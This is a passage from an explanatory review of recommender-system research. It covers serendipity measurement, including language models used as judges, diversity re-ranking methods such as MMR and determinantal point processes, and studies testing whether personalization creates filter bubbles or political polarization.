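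Kotkov and colleagues also tried to predict which films were serendipitous from data the site already had. Their best model used the predicted rating, the film's popularity and two measures of similarity to the user's past films. Given one serendipitous film and one other, it would pick the serendipitous one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Published formulas do no better at matching people's answers. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Kang, Zhao and Chen, 2025) tested four of them on the MovieLens survey and on a survey of 11,383 shoppers on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping app. The shoppers rated whether a recommended product was a pleasant surprise. The best formula combined relevance, diversity, unpopularity and distance from the user's history. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.05 for products and 0.06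 for films, where 0 means no relationship.

The survey questions may be part of the problem. Binst and Smets point out that a single item about pleasant surprise lumps together very different experiences, such as finding a bar for a date and developing a new interest in foraging. Many studies instead borrow novelty questions from ResQue, a general questionnaire whose designers thought separating novelty from serendipity would confuse people. Researchers can't use answers to those questions to tell a welcome discovery from something merely unfamiliar.

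Binst and Smets built a replacement on an earlier interview study, *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), which counts an experience as serendipitous if the content feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. All three are necessary, but each can take several forms, so researchers choose questions to suit the kind of serendipity they want to study. For "taste-broadening" serendipity, a respondent must at least somewhat agree that something was unusual for them, that it was intriguing, and that the encounter was fortuitous in some way.

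The researchers tested the wording of their questions on 27 people, who browsed services such as Instagram and Spotify and then talked through their answers. Some did not understand "hidden gem" until the researchers added an explanation. One Spotify user struggled with a question about expected content because he expected Spotify to show him things he didn't know. The interviews show how people understand the questions, but the resulting scores have yet to be tested against any formula.

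### Language models as judges

Surveys are expensive, so researchers have asked language models to answer in the user's place. Kang and colleagues gave a model the last ten items in a user's history and a recommended item, told it to act as that user, and asked for a serendipity rating from 1 to 5. They compared the model's ratings with the users' own.

| Method | Correlation, Taobao products | Correlation, MovieLens films |
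|---|---|---|
| Best formula | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Three models averaged, with extra data | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The models did better than the formulas, but a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's ratings. Kang and colleagues tried many combinations and reported the best as the last set-up, so its figures probably overstate its performance a little. People's ratings of a single item are also noisy, which limits how well any judge could do.

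More information about the user often made the judgments worse. Longer histories generally reduced agreement, as did age, gender and personality scores. On the Taobao data, the most useful addition about the user was a score from a curiosity questionnaire, which a service would have to ask users to complete. It raised one model's correlation from 0.10 to 0.18. A differently worded prompt from earlier research did not define serendipity, and it produced a negative correlation on the films.

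Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, used the MovieLens survey to compare four prompts. The best prompt had GPT-4o-mini assess relevance, then unexpectedness, then serendipity. With that prompt, the model's ratings were off by 0.85 points on average, and it correctly classified 47% of the films as negative, neutral or positive.

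Those figures are worse than they look, because most of the films had low serendipity scores. By the paper's counts of films at each score, a judge that always answered "2" would have been off by only 0.63 points and right for 62% of the films. That judge could never pick out a serendipitous film, and a model that could predict users' reactions ought to beat it.

Tokutake and colleagues then used this judge to compare six recommenders on three other datasets. No recommender designed for serendipity consistently did best, and an ordinary one sometimes did better. A weak judge can still compare systems fairly if its errors are random, because they average out over thousands of users. But if it systematically favours some items, such as films discussed often in its training data, averaging won't remove the bias.

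These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and other older models, and current ones may well judge better. The film survey covered only films that people had liked, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. Even a better model would lack information about what the user had seen or heard outside the service.

### Raising serendipity on Taobao

Taobao has used language models to find surprising products as well as to judge them. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes SERAL, a system that supplies products to the recommendation feed on the app's home page. One language model condenses a shopper's long history into a written profile. Another uses the profile and the shopper's recent behaviour to write the title of a product that might surprise and please them. The system then searches the catalogue for matches.

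To train the second model, the researchers had stronger models score several of its suggestions, and people decided the close cases. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring suggestions. Language models are too slow to run while a page loads, so the system prepares products in advance and stores them for up to 24 hours. It then mixes them with ordinary recommendations and gives them extra weight in the ranking.

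Surveying every shopper was impractical, so Xi and colleagues counted a product as serendipitous if the shopper clicked it and the app had not shown them its category during their last ten days of visits. For the online results, they dropped the click requirement and counted any product whose category, brand or seller had not appeared in that time. The table calls these products "unfamiliar".

| Change | Two-week test, against earlier serendipity features | Four months, against no serendipity features |
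|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar products as a share of those shown | +5.7 points | +17.4 points |
| Clicks on unfamiliar products | +29.6% | +820% |
| Purchases of unfamiliar products | +27.6% | +970% |
| All purchases | −0.7% | +1.0% |
| Users who scrolled past 200 products | +0.1% | +3.0% |

In SERAL's two-week test, the share of unfamiliar products rose from 18.3% to 24.0%, a relative increase of 31%, and clicks on them rose by about 30%. If shoppers saw roughly the same number of products overall, they clicked on unfamiliar ones at about the same rate as before. That would mean SERAL found more unfamiliar products of equal appeal, which is useful, but the rise in clicks does not show that each product was a better surprise.

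Yong, Li and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern at Dewu, a second Chinese shopping app with its own language-model system, in *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs*. The novelty rate rose by 4.6% for what the app showed and by 4.9% for clicks.

The four-month figures are better evidence that shoppers benefited, because total purchases and long browsing sessions both rose. People may scroll past 200 products because they enjoy it or because they can't find what they want, but the extra purchases favour the first explanation. The comparison covers all of Taobao's serendipity features together, so it does not isolate the contribution of the model that proposes products.

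None of these figures establishes serendipity, because serendipity depends on the shopper's reaction, which a log of what the app showed doesn't record. Clicks add some evidence, but someone may click on an odd product only to find out what it is. A purchase shows that the shopper wanted the product, but they may already have planned to buy it. For example, a shopper who buys washing-up liquid for the first time in a month meets the working definition without being surprised.

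Kotkov and colleagues describe a better design, in which researchers ask people whether a film is new and unexpected before they watch it, and whether they liked it afterwards. They could not use it because too few MovieLens users saved films to a list before watching them. A shopping app would have to interrupt people to ask these questions, but someone talking to an assistant may say "I'd never have thought of that" unprompted.

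## Trading relevance against diversity

Recommenders tend to produce repetitive lists when they score each item separately and show the highest-scoring ones. Two heist films with the same audience get almost the same score, so if one comes first, the other will probably come second. But a viewer who passes over the first film is less likely to want the second, and scoring each film separately can't account for this.

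Steck shows that the viewer from earlier, whose films are 70% romance and 30% action, can still get ten romances when the system also takes each film's popularity into account. He estimates from MovieLens ratings that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be picked as the tenth. If the top film in each genre has an appeal of 1, the viewer's tenth romance scores 0.7 / 2.1, or 0.33, and the best action film scores 0.30.

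Services usually balance relevance against diversity after scoring. A re-ranking step chooses the final list from the best-scoring candidates, based on how the items fit together.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a method for search engines that recommender engineers later adopted. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) starts with the most relevant item. It then gives every remaining candidate i a new score:

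MMR(i) = λ · rel(i) − (1 − λ) · max sim(i, j), over items j already in the list

The software adds the candidate with the highest score to the list, then recalculates the scores before choosing the next one. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the result is the ordinary ranking, and at 0 only dissimilarity counts.

Suppose the two heist films from earlier, A and B, have relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.85, and the romantic comedy, C, has a score of 0.6. A has a similarity of 0.9 to B and 0.2 to C. A comes first, and λ determines which film comes second.

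| λ | Score of B | Score of C | Second film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 | 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36 | C |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 | B |

B scores 0.25 better on relevance and 0.7 worse on similarity, so the two films tie when 0.25λ = 0.7(1 − λ), which gives a λ of about 0.74. That value depends on the scale of the scores. If the system halved all its relevance scores, the ranking by relevance would stay the same, but the films would tie at a λ of about 0.85. A λ that works well on one service may therefore work badly on another.

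### Determinantal point processes

MMR compares a candidate only with the most similar item already in the list. A determinantal point process instead assigns a probability to every possible set of items, with higher probabilities for sets whose items are relevant and unlike one another. According to *MAP Inference for Customized Determinantal Point Processes* (2020), the idea came from quantum physics, where it describes particles that repel each other.

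For two items with relevance q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the probability is proportional to the determinant of a two-by-two table. The table has q₁² and q₂² on the diagonal and q₁q₂s in the other two cells. Its determinant is the product of the diagonal cells minus the product of the other two:

det = q₁² q₂² − (q₁q₂s)² = q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

If the system must choose two of the three films, the chances are as follows.

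| Pair | Similarity | Determinant | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.111 | 17.7% |
| A, C | 0.2 | 0.280 | 44.6% |
| B, C | 0.3 | 0.237 | 37.7% |

The two heist films are the most relevant pair but the least likely to appear together. Each film can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its relevance. For two films, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram their arrows form, which shrinks towards zero as the arrows line up. For three or more films, it is a squared volume.

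Volume can reveal repetition that MMR misses. Suppose Ruth's list has a purely outdoor event at (4, 0) and a purely food event at (0, 3), and the next candidate is a picnic at (3, 3). The picnic has a cosine of only 0.71 with each event, but it adds no volume because the two events already cover both of its features. No three events can have any volume when each embedding has only two numbers, so a system needs embeddings with at least as many numbers as the list has items. The formula also squares s, so it treats exact opposites as duplicates, a flaw it shares with the Vendi score.

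Checking every possible set would take far too long, so YouTube's version, described in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater, 2018), uses an approximation. It adds one item at a time, always the one that most increases the determinant, according to *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025). Ibrahim and colleagues prefer to draw sets at random according to the probabilities, so that users get a new list when they refresh the page and the service gathers feedback on more items.

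### Calibrated re-ranking

Calibrated re-ranking aims for a particular mix instead of for difference as such. Steck chooses the list that maximizes

(1 − λ) · (sum of the items' scores) − λ · C(p, q)

where C is the mismatch between the user's history and the list. Here a higher λ gives less weight to relevance, the reverse of MMR. The software again adds one film at a time. After several romances, another one would increase the mismatch, so an action film can win the next place with a lower score. Steck proves that this step-by-step method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value of a closely related objective. The guarantee also holds for the first few films alone, which is useful when a phone shows only part of the list.

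The target can depend on the situation instead of the user's average history. On Spotify's home page, past listening is mostly music, and what people want varies with the time of day and the device. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) therefore learn a target mix of music, podcasts and audiobooks for each situation by trying different mixes and recording how users respond.

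### The trade-off curve

To measure how much relevance is lost as diversity increases, a researcher can run a re-ranker at many settings and plot the relevance of the resulting lists against their diversity. Choosing two films from three allows only three possible lists, so the plot would have only three points.

| List | Mean relevance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.875 | 0.1 |
| A, C | 0.75 | 0.8 |
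| B, C | 0.725 | 0.7 |

The list of B and C is worse than the list of A and C on both measures, so there is no reason to show it. The other two lists form the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto frontier, where a gain on one measure requires a loss on the other. Moving from A and B to A and C lowers relevance by 0.125 and raises distance by 0.7. The curve can't determine which of these two lists is better, because relevance and distance have no common unit.

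One solution is to let users decide how to balance relevance and diversity. Carbonell and Goldstein had five undergraduates search for information with MMR and with ordinary ranking, without telling them which they were using. Four of the five chose MMR for a final search task. The students preferred MMR for finding their way around a subject, and ordinary ranking for looking at related documents once they had found the right area. Carbonell and Goldstein recommend starting with a λ of about 0.3 for a broad view, then refining the query and raising λ to about 0.7.

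A large service can also run experiments to choose how strongly to diversify. In *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024) tested a diversification method on YouTube at strengths from 0.005 to 0.04. As the strength rose, people watched a wider range of topics and engaged more with creators new to them, but the average predicted relevance of the page fell. The number of daily users peaked at a strength of about 0.02, where neither diversity nor relevance was at its highest.

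### Why accuracy tests penalize variety

Most evidence for a trade-off comes from offline tests. Researchers hide part of each user's history, have the recommender predict it from the rest, and count how many hidden items appear in its recommendations. An item the user would have liked but had not yet found therefore counts as a mistake, a problem that also affects relevance-weighted novelty scores. Many of the hidden items also reached the user through an earlier recommender, so the test favours lists that resemble that system's choices.

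Recommendations can still be made more diverse with little measured loss of relevance. Chen (2025), in *Leveraging large language model embeddings to enhance diversity*, used language model embeddings to re-rank recommendations from three datasets. This gave the highest diversity of the methods Chen compared, with relatively minor losses in precision.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that a deeper problem with the usual accuracy measures is that they give credit for every good item in a list, even when the user will choose only one, such as a film for the evening. Suppose the viewer wants a romance tonight with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Films in the other genre are worth nothing, and the values of films in the right genre follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most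 are ordinary and a few are very good.

| List of ten | Expected total value | Expected value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romances | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 7 romances, 3 action films | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 romances, 5 action films | 5.0 | 2.28 |

A list of ten romances has the highest total value, but a list of seven romances and three action films gives the viewer a better film on average. The first few romances greatly improve the chance that the list includes a good one, while a tenth adds little. The action films give the viewer something to watch on evenings when they don't want a romance. Here the best list is also the calibrated one, even though the calculation includes no preference for variety or balance.

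The ideal mix depends on how much items vary in value. If the films' values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best split is about six to four. If a few films are worth far more than the rest, it helps to search longer within the favourite genre, and the best list has more than 70% romances. Sometimes the less popular category should get more space. Peng and colleagues point out that supermarkets give more room to ice cream than to milk, though more shoppers buy milk. Shoppers will accept almost any milk but may reject most flavours of ice cream.

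The model assumes that the user wants exactly one category and uses only a few of the items, so it suits choosing a film better than making a playlist that someone hears from start to finish. It shows that relevance and variety need not conflict when researchers measure relevance to the user properly. It does not show how often real services could increase both.

### Live tests of diversity

A live test randomly assigns users to different versions of a service and compares what they do. Wilhelm and colleagues reported "substantial short- and long-term increases in user engagement" from determinantal re-ranking on YouTube's homepage. *CAViaR* (2023) describes a video recommender that estimates how much repetition lowers interest in each item. In a live test, the recommender raised engagement by 1.7% and daily active users by 1.5%. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues,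 2023) used determinantal point processes, among other methods, to broaden representation in search results and recommendations. The effects on usefulness were neutral to positive.

Wang and colleagues tested a method at YouTube that chooses each video as if the user had rejected the ones above it. After placing a yoga video, the system lowers its estimate that the user wants yoga, so the next video is more likely to be about something else. The main experiment applied this to two intentions, watching a familiar creator and trying a new one. Daily active users rose by 0.05%, and a measure of enjoyment that combines viewing time, surveys and content quality rose by 0.09%. These effects are tiny for any one viewer but valuable to a company with billions of viewers.

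*Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) reports a two-week test in January 2025 in which the Dutch news site NU.nl compared three ways to diversify its recommendations. Interleaving took the top article from each of the site's six topics in turn. The other two methods started with twice as many articles as needed and repeatedly removed the one most similar to the rest. One judged similarity by the words in the articles, and the other used embeddings from BERT, an early language model.

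| Method | Click rate | Average similarity | Most common number of topics in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
| Interleaving topics | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Removing similar articles, by words | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |
| Removing similar articles, by embeddings | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |

Interleaving covered the most topics and got the fewest clicks. It often included topics that didn't interest the reader, and articles under different topics could still be about the same celebrity. The embedding method removed repetition more precisely. Its extra clicks fit Peng and colleagues' argument, because replacing a near-duplicate gives the reader another chance to find something worthwhile.

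In a later survey, NU.nl readers rated the embedding method's lists 3.69 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.38 for ordinary lists. They rated the embedding lists slightly lower for variety, at 3.48 against 3.67, but that difference could be due to chance. These ratings are weaker evidence than the clicks because only about 1.5% of the people who received the survey answered it, and the two kinds of list ran in different weeks.

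More varied recommendations drew fewer clicks in a test on pass Culture, a French government app. The app gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema, theatre and other culture, and aims to broaden their tastes. Ibrahim and colleagues divided about 400,000 users into three groups for ten days. The click rate was 0.54% with the ordinary recommender, 0.34% with a determinantal point process that took account of relevance, and 0.29% with one that considered only variety among the candidates. The app's own diversity score, which is based on points for categories, venues and genres new to the user, rose by 12% with the first process and 15% with the second.

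Those scores measure what the app showed, not what people chose. If clicks fell by the same proportion for familiar and unfamiliar items, users in the first determinantal group clicked on fewer unfamiliar items than before, because a 12% richer selection can't make up for 37% fewer clicks. Ten days is also too short to tell whether anyone's tastes broadened.

The results may differ because NU.nl chose five articles from the ten most relevant, so even the worst choice was a fairly good match. Pass Culture drew 60 items from 1,000, many of them presumably much weaker matches. It then sorted the list by popularity, so the random draw may have removed popular items that would otherwise have appeared at the top. Pass Culture's way of adding variety worsened its results considerably, but a more cautious version might have done much less harm.

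### Exploration and its delayed benefits

Exploration means showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. It often adds variety, but the main benefit may go to other users. A viewer who gets an untested video risks wasting time on it, and if the video is good, the service can recommend it to other viewers.

Ordinary live tests can't measure this benefit of exploration well, because both groups draw on the same videos. If exploration in one group uncovers a popular video, the other group gets it too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) solved this problem on a large short-video service by splitting the videos as well as the users. Each group could be shown only its own share of the videos, and one group had recommendation slots reserved for new or little-watched ones.

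The researchers counted how many videos succeeded after leaving the reserved places. Over three months, the exploring group had about 50% more videos pass each of several thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions. So exploration found future hits as well as videos with small audiences.

Su, Wang and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to test whether a larger supply helps viewers. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is indirect evidence for exploration, because random removal also takes away proven favourites, and losing those may hurt more than never discovering new ones.

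In a third, more direct experiment, some users spent six weeks with a ranking system that sometimes favoured videos with uncertain scores. The number of satisfied daily users rose compared with the ordinary system, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Some of the gain may have come from a taste for fresh videos rather than new interests. The count of satisfied users also relies on a model's predictions of survey responses, not on responses from every user.

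### Use, welfare and individual taste

People can use a product more without being better off. *On YouTube's recommendation system* reports that views fell by 20% immediately when YouTube began using watch time in recommendations. The company accepted the fall because it believed viewers were getting more value. But the post concedes that "not all watchtime is equal", and its author admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. A more varied feed could keep people watching in the same way, because there would always be something different to watch. Surveys help, but they usually cover a particular video or session, not whether the person wishes they had spent the evening differently.

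An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Wang and colleagues used a model to predict whether each user wanted to try a new creator. Each person's prediction varied over the day, but their daily average was fairly stable and differed from other people's. Users were more likely to explore late in a long session, perhaps because they had caught up with their usual channels. The new method showed people with a fairly strong predicted wish to explore about as many unfamiliar creators as before, but they watched 4% more of those creators' videos. It showed fewer unfamiliar creators to people with little predicted wish to explore.

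Matching the amount of variety to the person seems better than choosing one setting for everyone. *Personalized Re-ranking for Improving Diversity in Live Recommender Systems* (2020) applies the same idea to determinantal point processes. But YouTube's model learned who wanted to explore from whether people watched new creators shown on their page. Someone who was shown few new creators, or only unappealing ones, would seem to prefer the familiar, and the system would then show them even fewer new creators.

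## The filter bubble: three claims and the evidence for each

In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the American political activist Eli Pariser built a much broader argument on the loop between what a service shows people and what it learns about them. In an extract, *Cause for Concern*, he describes personalized websites as prediction engines that guess what each user will want next. Together, he says, they create "a unique universe of information for each of us".

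Pariser argues that the filter bubble differs from older one-sided media because nobody else shares your bubble, you can't see how it works, and you never chose to enter it. People who turn on Fox News know roughly what slant to expect, but people who search on Google don't know what the company has assumed about them.

Pariser's own evidence was mostly anecdotal. In *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 interview with The Marginalian, he describes running Google searches with a friend and getting almost entirely different results. Two people comparing screens can't tell how often such differences occur or whether personalization caused them.

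The argument makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Personalization narrows what people see.
2. It narrows what they see more than their own choices would.
3. The narrowing changes what they believe.

Any of these claims can be true even if the next is false. Ruth's events app might show her only group rides because those are all she would have picked anyway. A news app might hide every article she disagrees with and still not change her opinions.

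People often confuse the filter bubble with selective exposure and echo chambers. Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose material they already agree with, and an echo chamber is a setting in which people hear only from the like-minded. Suppose Ruth never reads an argument against new cycle lanes. If she scrolls past articles that make one, that is selective exposure. If all her friends are cyclists and none of them shares any of these articles, she is in an echo chamber. If a service uses what it has inferred about her to withhold articles she would otherwise have seen, she is in a filter bubble.

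### Narrower recommendations over time

Simple arithmetic shows how a feedback loop could narrow what people see. Suppose a service suggests either a bike ride or a food event each evening to users who like both equally and accept every suggestion. Each user's record starts with one imaginary booking of each kind. The service suggests a ride with a probability equal to the share of rides in the record.

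A user who happens to get a ride on the first evening has a two-thirds chance of another on the second. Early luck tends to persist, so after many evenings about half the users will have at least three-quarters of their bookings in one category, although none of them prefers that category.

A slight preference makes the result more predictable. If users accept 60% of rides and 50% of food events, the share of rides moves very slowly towards 100%. Among users who like both equally, a little exploration prevents the narrowing. If the service ignores the record one evening in five and picks either type with equal probability, their bookings drift back towards an even split.

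Researchers have simulated such loops with real film ratings and more realistic recommenders, but they still have to assume how people respond to what they see. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, point to earlier work suggesting that the loop of training on data shaped by past recommendations can make users' behaviour more alike, whereas Pariser expected personalization to pull people apart.

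Records of real users show some narrowing. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, 2014) is a study of MovieLens that drew on 17 years of data, according to Communications of the ACM. The researchers compared films by tags describing their content. They left out each user's first 15 ratings and those from the next three months, because people may have been rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared the early blocks with the late ones.

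As users rated more films, both their recommendations and the films they rated became less diverse. But the decline was smaller for users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks than for those who never took any. Nguyen concludes that people's viewing tends to narrow by itself as their tastes develop, and that a recommender can slow this.

The study's design doesn't fully support that conclusion, because users chose whether to follow recommendations. People who like trying new films may be more willing to take suggestions. MovieLens is also a university research project that predicts ratings, so the result may not apply to a service designed to keep people watching.

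How much a system narrows exposure depends on what its designers ask it to do. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, gave three language models the viewing histories of 97 Americans. A model re-ordered the 30 videos YouTube recommended after each of 9,848 overlapping ten-video stretches.

When told only to personalize, the models ranked relevant videos higher than YouTube had, but they narrowed the political range near the top of the list. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. Nobody watched the re-ordered lists, so the experiment measures what people would have been offered, not what they would have chosen. Ghasemian and colleagues also cite recent audits of YouTube's own recommender, which found only very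 mild ideological narrowing.

So personalization can narrow what people see, and sometimes does. On the large services that outsiders have studied, the narrowing looks modest.

### Facebook's 2015 study and its critics

To test whether personalization narrows exposure more than people's own choices do, a researcher has to separate the two effects. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who all worked for Facebook, tried to do this in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), using data on 10.1 million American users.

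They looked at "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and scored each article by the politics of the people who shared it. An article was cross-cutting for a liberal if mainly conservatives shared it, and vice versa. They then measured how much cross-cutting news remained after each step between publication and a click.

Ranking made cross-cutting articles 8% less likely than agreeable ones to reach liberals, and 5% less likely to reach conservatives. Users' own clicks reduced this relative likelihood by a further 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives. The last two rows of the table apply these reductions to the shares in the row for friends.

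| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If people saw articles at random | 45% | 40% |
| Among articles their friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| After Facebook's ranking | about 22% | about 34% |
| Among articles they clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

The largest drop for liberals came from their choice of friends, which fits an echo chamber better than a filter bubble. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did.

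Critics first objected to the sample. Only 9% of Facebook users stated their politics on their profile, and the researchers could interpret 46% of those statements, which left about 4% of users. People who state their politics probably read political news differently from people who don't. Crooked Timber's *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?* (2015) adds that the study also required people to log in at least four days a week, which removed around 30% of users.

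Christian Sandvig raised a deeper objection in *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), a post on the Social Media Collective research blog. Users choose from what the ranking has already selected, and the ranking depends partly on their earlier choices. Sandvig argued that it makes no sense to ask whether ranking or user choice matters more, because they always operate together.

In a reply that Gizmodo republished, Pariser admitted that ranking had a smaller effect than he would have guessed. But he pointed out that for liberals, ranking had a slightly larger effect than their own clicks, so Facebook's summary did not fit its results for liberals.

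Sandvig's objection undermines the comparison between ranking and choice, but not the 5% and 8% figures, which are small whether or not the effect of users' choices is larger. However, those figures measure only the effect of ranking. If Facebook's earlier suggestions influenced whom people befriended or which pages they followed, the study would attribute that influence to users' own networks.

Later evidence on Facebook's ranking is mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Those users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) found that ranking increased political segregation. Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 study, disputes this in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*.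 He argues that scoring whole websites greatly overstates the effect, since a site's average can hide large differences between its articles.

### Copying a viewer, then letting YouTube choose

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), held a person's history constant. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, some of whom watched mostly centrist videos and others varying amounts of far-right ones. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

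One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three chose only from recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. An extra experiment with far-left histories gave similar results. YouTube therefore recommended milder videos to the heaviest partisan viewers than they chose themselves, which is the opposite of what Pariser's argument predicts.

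Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. They had accounts watch 30 videos from a far-right viewing history and then switch to a centrist one. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage became neutral on average after about the same number, but a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch. When accounts started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage adjusted more slowly.

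The 30-video result means that a viewer can leave a political niche on YouTube fairly easily by watching something else, but not that viewers actually do. Pariser's point about invisibility still applies, since someone who hasn't noticed the niche has no reason to leave it.

The comparison has a weakness because YouTube also influenced the real person's next 60 videos. Some probably came from recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have helped form the person's tastes. The experiment therefore compares a person using YouTube with a program that watches whatever YouTube recommends. A person with extreme tastes could still find the one extreme video in a mostly moderate list.

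The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce what it called borderline content. Nobody can now rerun the older system. The accounts went through months' worth of viewing in two or three days, which might have affected how the recommender responded.

An experiment with real viewers suggests that their choices depend heavily on what YouTube offers. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent users who installed a browser extension for a month. For some, the extension played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a background tab so that YouTube would treat the user as a news viewer. Others saw a banner about the benefits of following the news.

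The banner had no observable effect. The background videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and people then watched more news, from a wider political range. The effect on political range was strongest among conservatives and lasted after the extension stopped playing the videos. Over the month, recommendations influenced viewing more than viewing influenced recommendations.

These two YouTube studies are compatible. The recommender did not push partisans further toward the extremes, but it strongly influenced whether people saw news at all. Pariser worried about this too, saying in his interview with The Marginalian that what people are likely to click on is not what they need to know. This part of his argument has better evidence than the claim that recommenders isolate people from opposing views.

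### Null results on political opinions

Even if a feed is narrow, reading it may not change anyone's mind. Researchers usually test this by measuring people's policy views and their affective polarization, which is how much more they dislike the other party than their own.

Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage. They ran three experiments with 7,851 people in total. Participants gave their opinions, came back a week later, and watched up to five videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. Some got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides.

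The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but had little effect on affective polarization or on opinions about either policy.

Watching five videos in one sitting is a weak test of an argument about years of exposure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not address long-term exposure or especially susceptible people. The design also compares one recommender with another, and both supplied political videos. Still, the result does count against the idea that a short run of one-sided recommendations can radicalize an ordinary viewer.

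The experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election lasted much longer. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About one in five users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

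The researchers then ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 volunteers, moving like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. The like-minded share averaged 36.2% in that group and 53.7% for everyone else. None of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed detectably, and the sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A change of that size would move an average person past about 5% of the population.

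Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the same election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly over three months. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that removing reshared posts didn't change attitudes either. Employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on the study of like-minded sources, but the academics had the final say over its analysis and Meta could not block publication.

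These are strong experiments, but they test whether a narrow feed's effects can be reversed, not whether it has any. Most participants had presumably used Facebook for years. If like-minded posts had already shaped their views, seeing a third fewer of them for three months might not undo that. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content partly because increasing it might have harmed people.

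Also, most of the posts that replaced the lost ones came from sources that leaned neither way, so the volunteers saw only slightly more from the other side. They engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts that still reached them, which may have partly offset the change.

### Experiments that found effects

*Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* describes two experiments with working news recommenders, one with 1,786 people in Germany and one with 1,306 in the United States. When the recommender favoured news that matched users' political views, political moderates in both countries became more ideologically polarized, but their dislike of the other side did not increase.

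Moderates may simply have more room to move, since people with extreme views can't become much more extreme. That would also help explain why studies that average over everyone find so little effect.

In Germany, a balanced news recommender reduced affective polarization among moderates compared with a random selection of news, but increased it among people with extreme views.

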